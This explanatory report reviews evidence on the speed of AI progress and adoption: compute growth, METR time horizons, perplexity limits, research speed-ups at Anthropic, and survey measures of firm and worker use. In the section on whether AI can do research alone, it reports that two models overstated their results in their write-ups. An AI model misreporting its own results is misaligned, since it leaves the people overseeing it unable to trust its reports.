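The matched years, which run from 2003 to 2010, also give a rough idea of speed. The internet took eight to 15 years after it opened to commerce to reach the levels that generative AI reached within about three years of ChatGPT's launch. This comparison exaggerates AI's lead because the matched countries are mostly those where the internet spread late. In 18 of the 19 countries without a match, including Germany, France and Sweden, internet adoption was already well above AI's 2025 level in the first usable survey.

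A similar method can measure how quickly workers adopt a technology. The steepness of a logistic curve depends only on how quickly the share of workers using the technology rises between two surveys, not on when it launched. The table uses the American workplace figures from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* and assumes that every worker will eventually use each technology.

| Technology | Change in share of workers | Implied 10–90 time |
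|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 33% to 45%, mid-2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 16 years |
| Internet | 16% to 42%, 1997 to 2001 | About 13 years |
| Computer | 25% to 46%, 1984 to 1993 | About 42 years |

AI has recently been spreading through American workplaces about as fast as the internet did, and much faster than the computer did. It gained most of its lead over the internet before mid-2024, reaching a third of workers in under two years.

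These times are rough. The internet's share was still 42% in 2003, so measuring over a longer period would make the internet's spread look slower. The times also depend on the assumed ceiling on adoption. If only 60% of workers will ever use AI, its 10–90 time is about nine years.

### Will past delays apply to AI?

The slowest parts of diffusion may still be to come. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can give millions of people a new capability in a day, but those people may take years to change how they work. Organisations, laws and professional rules change even more slowly, since many people have to agree. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the disadvantages of not modernising it are obvious.

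Their central claim is that better AI will not remove these delays, because most of the causes lie outside the technology. They expect AI to speed up tasks that earlier software has already made fairly efficient, leaving the real bottlenecks in place. They therefore think that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change how fast anyone expects AI to spread.

Some of their evidence concerns how little people use the AI tools available to them. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Prospect describes two of their other examples. Systems for predicting sepsis often failed when hospitals used them on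 real patients, and driverless cars took much longer than expected because roads present so many unusual situations.

The thinking-model example also supports the opposite view. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Much of the delay came from people not bothering to choose a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that step with one release. The sepsis and driving examples are partly about systems that did not work well enough, a problem that better AI can solve, so they don't show that a system that works well will spread slowly.

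oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the reasoning itself. AI's effects may be gradual at first, but this doesn't show that AI will continue to resemble past technologies.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that capable AI could help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent might write the software that connects it to a firm's records, test the result and train the staff. It might also use the same programs and forms as a human employee, which would leave the firm much less to redesign. This would help most where adoption is delayed by scarce or expensive skilled work. It would help less where a regulator has to approve a system, a court has to decide who is liable, or a union opposes the change. In those cases AI could prepare the paperwork, but someone with authority would still have to agree.

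New firms can avoid some of the obstacles inside existing ones by organising around AI from the start. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites studies in which generative AI raised the number of new firms by 10 to 20% in the industries most suited to it. But this route can be slow, judging by the computing era. By 1998, American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of payroll jobs. AI-based firms might grow faster, especially if they need few employees, but they would still have to win customers and meet the same regulations.

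AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median dates for the two were 2047 and 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, however, because answers to such surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Recent adoption figures give the self-adoption argument little support so far. If better AI makes itself easier to adopt, firms should take it up faster as models improve. In November 2025, 17% of American firms used AI, and Goldschlag reports that firms' plans implied an increase of about four percentage points over the next six months. By October 2026 the share was 24%, a rise of seven points in 11 months, so adoption grew at almost exactly the planned pace even though models improved greatly over that period.

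But this survey counts a firm as soon as it uses AI for anything, and AI agents would probably help more with the later work of integrating AI into a business. A better test would be to follow hospitals, banks and other organisations from buying an AI system to using it routinely, and record how long they spend on software, training and approval. If each new generation of models shortens the time spent on software and training but not on approval, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what limits the speed of adoption, and faster progress in AI will do little to change that limit.

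## How can progress inside AI laboratories be measured?

AI can improve quickly even while hospitals and banks are slow to adopt it. Researchers track that improvement by measuring the computing power that goes into AI models, the models' scores on tests, and the speed of the research that produces them. A few companies hold most of this data and rarely share it.

### Compute and effective compute

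Computing power, or compute, is the easiest of these to count. Davidson breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, as long as the rates are in logarithms:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(computation per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

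The last two terms together give the growth of physical training compute. Gan cites a 2022 finding that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. For software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling.

| Component | Growth per year | In log units |
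|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 4-fold | 1.39 |
| Software efficiency | 2.5-fold | 0.92 |
| Effective compute | 10-fold | 2.31 |

At this rate, developers would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold distance in four years, half the time in his simple calculation. But the figure for physical compute is old, and the estimates of software progress differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's range for software is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so the crossing could take between about 2.7 and 5 years. His main source also tracks the compute needed to run models, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train them.

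The leading AI companies have been increasing their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half. Their share cannot rise above 100%, so at some point their compute will grow only as fast as factories can supply chips.

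Compute is an input, like the number of tractors on a country's farms, and it can grow much faster than what it produces. Companies use some of it to serve customers. The rest may bring diminishing returns. Gan's models use the assumption that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. If so, research speed doubles once a year while compute doubles every six months. A count of chips also leaves out how developers use them. A company can make much better models by changing its training methods, without a larger training run.

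### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they take skilled people. METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and times them. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

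A task's length is the time it takes a person. A model with a horizon of eight hours might finish an eight-hour task in ten minutes, but it fails at such tasks half the time, so no one can rely on it for a full day's work. If its chance of making a fatal mistake is the same for each minute of task length, it succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks of up to about 73 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to seven minutes.

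The choice of 50% hardly affects the measured speed. Tadepalli notes that METR's researchers found the same doubling time for an 80% horizon. On the current version of the test, the longest horizon of any model doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days from 2023 (6.9-fold). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports a similar trend on the earlier version, with doubling times of 185 days in 2024 and about 135 in 2025.

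The choice of tasks matters more. METR had estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that after METR added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, its estimates of progress became much faster. The test needs longer tasks as models improve, and timing a professional on a month-long task takes a month. The part of the new test that Tadepalli uses has only 96 tasks.

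Tadepalli also cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. It could lengthen further, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Growth in the horizon is most useful for measuring takeoff if we can estimate how much more work AI can do as a result. Tadepalli estimates this for AI research by assuming that the work is divided among short and long tasks in the same proportions as on METR's test. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If AI could already do half of all research work, two more doublings would bring it to 92%. But the test contains few long tasks, so the true figure could be anywhere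 from 30% to 73% instead of 60%. METR also did not choose its tasks to represent the work of AI researchers.

### Why test scores follow an S-curve

Most AI tests have a maximum score, so their scores follow an S-curve even when AI is progressing steadily. If a model answers a question correctly whenever its ability exceeds the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve, a steady rise in ability produces a score that climbs slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The probit model of adoption works the same way, with buyers in place of questions.

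The curve of test scores over time is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year. The score goes from 10% to 90% in 1.3 years if the difficulty of the questions has a standard deviation of 5 points, and in 5.1 years if the standard deviation is 20 points.

Benchmark scores can rise abruptly. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, leading models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026, although people could solve all of it. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A logistic curve through these two points has a 10–90 time (the time taken to rise from 10% to 90%) of about six months. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports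 that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Those two scores imply a 10–90 time of about nine months.

Neither figure measures the speed of takeoff. Researchers struggle to interpret adopter shares because they don't know the ceiling. Here they know it exactly, but it is only the highest score the test allows. A model that scores 97.6% might be barely good enough for the test or far beyond it. The way a company runs the test also affects the score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

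Combining many tests is one way to avoid the ceiling, because harder tests can still measure progress after models master the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in this index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Models that reason at length before they answer made an initial jump in performance, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fitted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

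An index like this has no natural unit. When a model gains ten points, nobody can say how much more work it can do, or whether the next ten points will matter more.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on test questions. Pachocki also argued that companies should use perplexity in shared safety standards.

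A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

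*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to measure how fast pretraining loss was falling. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

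Part of this change may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. The held-out code sample is small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the token change came well before 2026, so it cannot explain why the loss began to fall faster that year.

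Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it would make a poor limit on its own. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Loss leaves out everything a model gains in this second stage. The table shows how large those gains can be, using figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) for four OpenAI models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

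| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but scores lower than o1 and o3, which are reasoning models.

Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could change the number by adjusting the training data or the test format, and that they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining they gave up.

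In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would not prevent. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all the reasoning models. Such a limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the leading companies' models behave the same way. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly if a limit made every company concentrate on the later stages of training.

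The same gap makes perplexity unreliable for timing a takeoff. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone tracking only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and might now think that AI is progressing seven times as fast as before.

Companies also can't yet compare their loss levels with each other, since each measures loss on its own code. Even on the same code, Davidmanheim notes, Anthropic's models would have lower perplexity per token because they split each word into more tokens. Companies could make their results comparable by measuring loss per character on a shared text. Loss also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. A slowdown in the curve could therefore mean that progress had slowed or that the models had little left to learn from the text.

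### What research speed-up means

A research speed-up is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. With a speed-up of two, researchers make a year's progress in six months.

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff care about this speed-up more than any other number because the progress it produces can increase it further. Eight steps of progress that would each take people a year would take four years in total at a constant speed-up of two. If the speed-up instead starts at one and doubles after every step, they would take just under two years, and the last step would take about three days.

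Each step may also be harder than the one before, which could stop the process from sustaining itself. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, two conditions must hold for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. First, each doubling of cumulative research effort must make AI more than twice as efficient, so that the same chips can do more than twice as much research. Second, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck.

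Under Tadepalli's best estimates, both conditions hold, but the first holds only narrowly, with each doubling of effort making AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Both held in 49% of simulations, but he warns against treating that figure as a probability. The model also does not account for any shortage of compute for experiments. The rate at which AI is becoming more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. Knowing exactly how fast the time horizon is growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty. AI companies could therefore help forecasters most by publishing how much compute their models need to do the same task from year to year.

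People use "speed-up" for at least three different things: faster coding, faster work by researchers, and faster progress overall. The differences between them are large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If only algorithms speed up, and they normally provide half of the progress, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
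2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' effective labour. Researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace for several months takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. The factor of ten is very uncertain, mainly because it depends on how much compute for experiments matters relative to labour. The more compute matters, the larger the speed-up researchers would need to double progress.

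### How fast is Anthropic's research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure a research speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

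METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

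Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Comparing current progress with the period before October 2025 may also understate AI's total effect, because researchers already had help from AI by then.

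Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used METR's two figures to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. This matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. They then kept only the runs of their forecasting model in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026. In the median run, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. The median date was later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May. The forecast therefore depends on both the current size of the speed-up and how fast it has been growing, and there is even less evidence about its growth.

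They also tried simpler methods. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027, and extending the trend in the speed-ups its staff report gives mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but they are not independent because the data for both come from one company.

Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress, which is met when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. With an uncertainty of at least 0.3 either way, this figure cannot be distinguished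 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. A year earlier, few forecasters expected anything similar so soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

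### Why surveys, code counts and trials disagree

Estimates of how much AI helps the people who build it range from almost nothing to twelvefold.

| Evidence | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR's controlled trial | 1.04 to 1.2 | Time taken on coding tasks |
| Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate | 1.7 | All labour in AI research |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | Staff members' own estimates |
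| Anthropic's engineering output, 2026 against 2024 | 8 | Work produced |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, late 2026 | 12 | Staff members' own estimates |

The estimates vary partly because the models improved a great deal between the first estimates and the last. But the methods would probably give different estimates even if they were all applied on the same day.

In a controlled trial, researchers allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, then compare how long the tasks take. Of these methods, only this one includes a direct comparison with work done without AI. The AI Futures Project notes that METR considered the speedup measured in its trial too low, because developers who thought AI would be useful to them were less likely to join. A trial of set tasks also leaves out projects that nobody would attempt without AI. Kokotajlo weighed the trial against the April survey and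 Greenblatt's estimate and settled on a twofold speedup for coding.

Surveys include those projects but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. An engineer who says "four times faster" could mean only the tasks they give to AI or their whole week's work. METR's earlier research found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately, and the LessWrong commenter wunan adds that they tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

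Counts of code are objective, but they measure volume rather than progress. OraCore's *Anthropic’s own data says AI is already building AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software as of May 2026, and that engineers' output was about eight times its 2024 level. When code takes less effort to write, engineers write more of it for less important purposes. They may also accept longer programs than they would have written themselves.

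Writing code is only part of an AI laboratory's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If engineers spend 60% of their time writing code and AI makes this eight times faster, their work takes 0.4 + 0.6/8 = 0.475 of the time it used to, a speed-up of only 2.1 times. METR has separately argued that eight times the output plausibly means a slightly more than twofold speed-up for Anthropic's researchers.

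Anthropic has since started to publish a broader measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each. This avoids counting lines of code, but Anthropic does its own rating and has published only the totals.

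### Can AI do the research by itself?

Two tests gave AI whole research problems instead of measuring how much it helped people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had done the studies rejected both results.

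The percentages come from only three research problems, so they are not precise estimates of what AI can do. The Epoch AI test also becomes less useful over time. Two newer models scored higher on it without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores may reflect memory as well as ability.

The results are compatible with a large speed-up, because researchers at Anthropic can supply the ideas and leave the engineering to AI. But Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up. If choosing ideas and judging results used to take a fifth of researchers' time, and AI can't help with either, researchers can work at most five times as fast, however good AI becomes at everything else. The tenfold speed-up Cotra calculates and the twelvefold one staff report would require that share to be under a tenth, or AI to be much better at helping researchers with ideas than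 at producing them alone.

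## How fast are people and firms adopting AI?

Estimates of the share of people or firms outside AI laboratories that used AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to almost nine-tenths, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted as use.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey American adults every quarter. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* gives their latest figure for use at work and the latest figure from the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) publishes a broader figure that includes personal use. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts how many of its customers pay for AI. Kharazian (2026) reports the October count in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* covers a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.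 Benaich (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in *AI adoption in 2026*.

| Survey or data | Who | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Stanford | Individuals in the US | Generative AI at work or in personal life | 62%, May 2026 |
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees, except farms | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24%, October 2026 |
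| Ramp | Over 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | 56.8%, October 2026 |
| Executive survey | Senior executives at US firms | Any current use of AI by the firm | 78%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |

Stanford's page collects other groups' surveys, and its 62% figure probably comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's. Their Equitable Growth paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, puts use among all adults at 45% in August 2024 and tracks it to May 2026, the month of Stanford's figure. If both figures come from their survey, use rose by 17 percentage points in 21 months. It is less certain that use at work is still rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Gallup's survey also shows it rising towards 50%, but that a survey by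 Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a recent fall.

The Census Bureau's sample is the closest to a cross-section of American firms, most of which are very small. It includes about 1.2 million businesses, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of only around 10% in the winter of 2025–26. If firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than other firms, the estimated adoption rate will be biased, and a larger sample won't correct it.

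Ramp's figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but it includes subscriptions that nobody opens. It also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. McKinsey's respondents are unusual in another way, since 36% work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

### A break in the Census series

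When the Census Bureau began asking about AI in September 2023, it asked whether a business had used it "in producing goods or services". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not know how to answer this, and that a firm using AI only in its finance or sales department would have to say no. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead. The share of firms answering yes had risen from 3.7% to 10% in a little over two years under the old question, and it rose to 17% as soon as the question changed.

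Joining the two series exaggerates the acceleration in firm adoption because the survey question changed between them. The joined series rises by 14 percentage points in the year to October 2026, after rising by about three points a year before that. But seven of the 14 points appeared within the month when the question changed, which gave firms little time to change their use of AI. The table shows how this affects the measured speed. Its 10–90 times assume that every firm will eventually use AI.

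| Data used | Change | Points per year | Implied 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question | 3.7% to 10%, September 2023 to October 2025 | 3.0 | 8.6 years |
| New question | 17% to 24%, November 2025 to October 2026 | 7.6 | 9.3 years |
| Both, joined | 10% to 24%, October 2025 to October 2026 | 14 | 4.2 years |

If the joined series continued on its current trend, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2027. Projecting from the new question's data alone moves that date to early 2029.

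Even without the jump, adoption rises more than twice as many percentage points per year under the new question. This is also partly an effect of the broader wording, which magnifies changes as well as levels. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend to the old series that rises 1.2 points a year until about August 2024 and 4.4 points a year after that. If 1.7 times as many firms count as adopters under the new question, 4.4 points a year becomes 7.5, almost exactly the pace since November 2025. Adoption does seem to have accelerated, but in 2024, before the question changed. Poleg estimated the turning point from the same data and calls the result exploratory.

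Multiplying the whole old series by 1.7 would be a crude correction because the effect of the new question varied by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, reports that the new question raised measured adoption by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in their offices but not on the production line. A researcher comparing industries would need a separate correction for each one.

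There may also have been a smaller but real acceleration in 2026. The Economic Innovation Group gives the first result under the new question as 17.3%, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for the two weeks to 3 May. Adoption rose by 2.5 points in about half a year, then by about four points in the next five months. The results had fluctuated between 17% and 20% during the winter and spring, so several more are needed to confirm the acceleration.

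### Why workers report more AI use than firms

In late 2025, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for work, but only 18% of firms said they used any AI. Much of the difference comes from firm size. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. They are also the most likely to use AI, with 37% doing so by the Census Bureau's count. They therefore contribute only about 0.3 percentage points to the share of firms that use AI, but about 21 points to the share of workers whose employer uses it. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%.

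The two surveys still seem to conflict, because in one, firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, while in the other, 41% of workers use it for their jobs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* partly explains this. The Census Bureau also asked firms whether their workers used AI in work tasks, and firms with 41% of employment said yes, including some that had not formally adopted AI. But the two surveys would agree only if every employee of those firms used it.

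Some of the remaining gap comes from what each survey covers. The 41% includes people who use AI only occasionally, and 35% had used it in the previous week. The Census Bureau surveys businesses with employees, so it misses public-sector workers and the self-employed. The person who fills in the form may also not know whether colleagues use AI, and 10 to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used it. Allen doubts that secret use by employees is still a major cause of the gap, since executives themselves report so much use.

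Weighting explains less of the difference between the Census Bureau's results and those from executives. The executives' 78% is already weighted by employment, so it should be compared with the Census Bureau's employment-weighted 32%, not 18%. Weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. These figures suggest that the questions and the people answering them matter at least as much as differences in sampling, which Allen thinks are the main reason the surveys disagree. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that the Census Bureau asks one general question, while a European Union survey lists eight specific technologies. A list probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Executives may know more about their firms than other respondents, but they may also feel pressure to report that they are using AI to become more efficient.

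The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming is the best guide to the share of workers who use AI, because workers report their own use. The executives' figure is closer to an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI through their employer.

### Are businesses on course for 80% by 2028?

In 2025, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to Ramp's data and projected that about 80% of American businesses would be paying for AI by 2028. Many of Ramp's customers were in technology and finance, so Epoch AI reweighted the data to match the mix of American businesses. By that measure, the share paying for AI was approaching 40% in 2025.

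Ramp's share reached 56.8% in October 2026. If it had followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, rising from 40% in mid-2025 to 80% at the start of 2028, it would have been a little over 60% by then. If the curve instead reached 80% at the end of 2028, the share would have been about 56%. Adoption is therefore either slightly behind the forecast or in line with it, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year.

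Ramp's recent figures point to the later date or beyond. Its adoption share was 44.8% in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and 56.8% a year later. A logistic curve through those two figures reaches 80% in early 2029. Even this may be optimistic, because Ramp changed its method in mid-2026 to track AI purchases better, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains, and the change could have added some of the 12 points gained over the year. The 56.8% also lacks Epoch AI's reweighting, which would probably lower it.

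The projection looks much worse against the Census Bureau's series, which would reach 80% in about 2032 if it kept growing at its recent speed. The Census Bureau's survey counts firms that use only free AI, so its share should be higher than Ramp's, which counts only paying firms. But it is less than half of Ramp's, which suggests that Ramp's customers are far ahead of the typical American business, that the Census Bureau is missing much of the AI use, or both.

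### Adoption in other countries

AI use varies even more between countries than between surveys. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It puts weekly users worldwide at 700 million or more, a total that ChatGPT alone has since passed.

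Among the four countries in the executive survey, the share of firms using AI ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. A later round in mid-2026 added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that adoption was still highest in the United States and lowest in Mexico and South Africa, though executives expected the gaps to narrow.

Some of these gaps may last. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find that differences in the make-up of the workforce and the kinds of firms explain an important part of the adoption gap between Europe and the United States. A country with many small firms could therefore stay below the American level for years, even if its firms adopt AI as quickly as American firms of the same size. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

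In the mid-2026 survey of executives, only 4% of firms, on balance, expected to go from using no AI to using some in the next three years. In most of the countries surveyed, firms forecast that use of generative AI would fall. If these executives are right, firm adoption by their definition is close to its maximum, and any large increase in AI use will have to come from firms that already use it.

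### How much do people use it?

Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. The table uses Allen's figures from the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming.

| Use of generative AI at work | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| At least once in the past week | 26.3% | 35.2% |
| Every day in the past week | 9.1% | 12.0% |

Daily use grew at almost the same rate as overall use, so about 29% of users were daily users in both years. By this measure, more people were using AI, but the average user was not using it more often. According to Poleg, weekly use has since risen to nearly four in ten workers. When personal use is included, nearly 90% of AI users use it every week and about a quarter use it every day.

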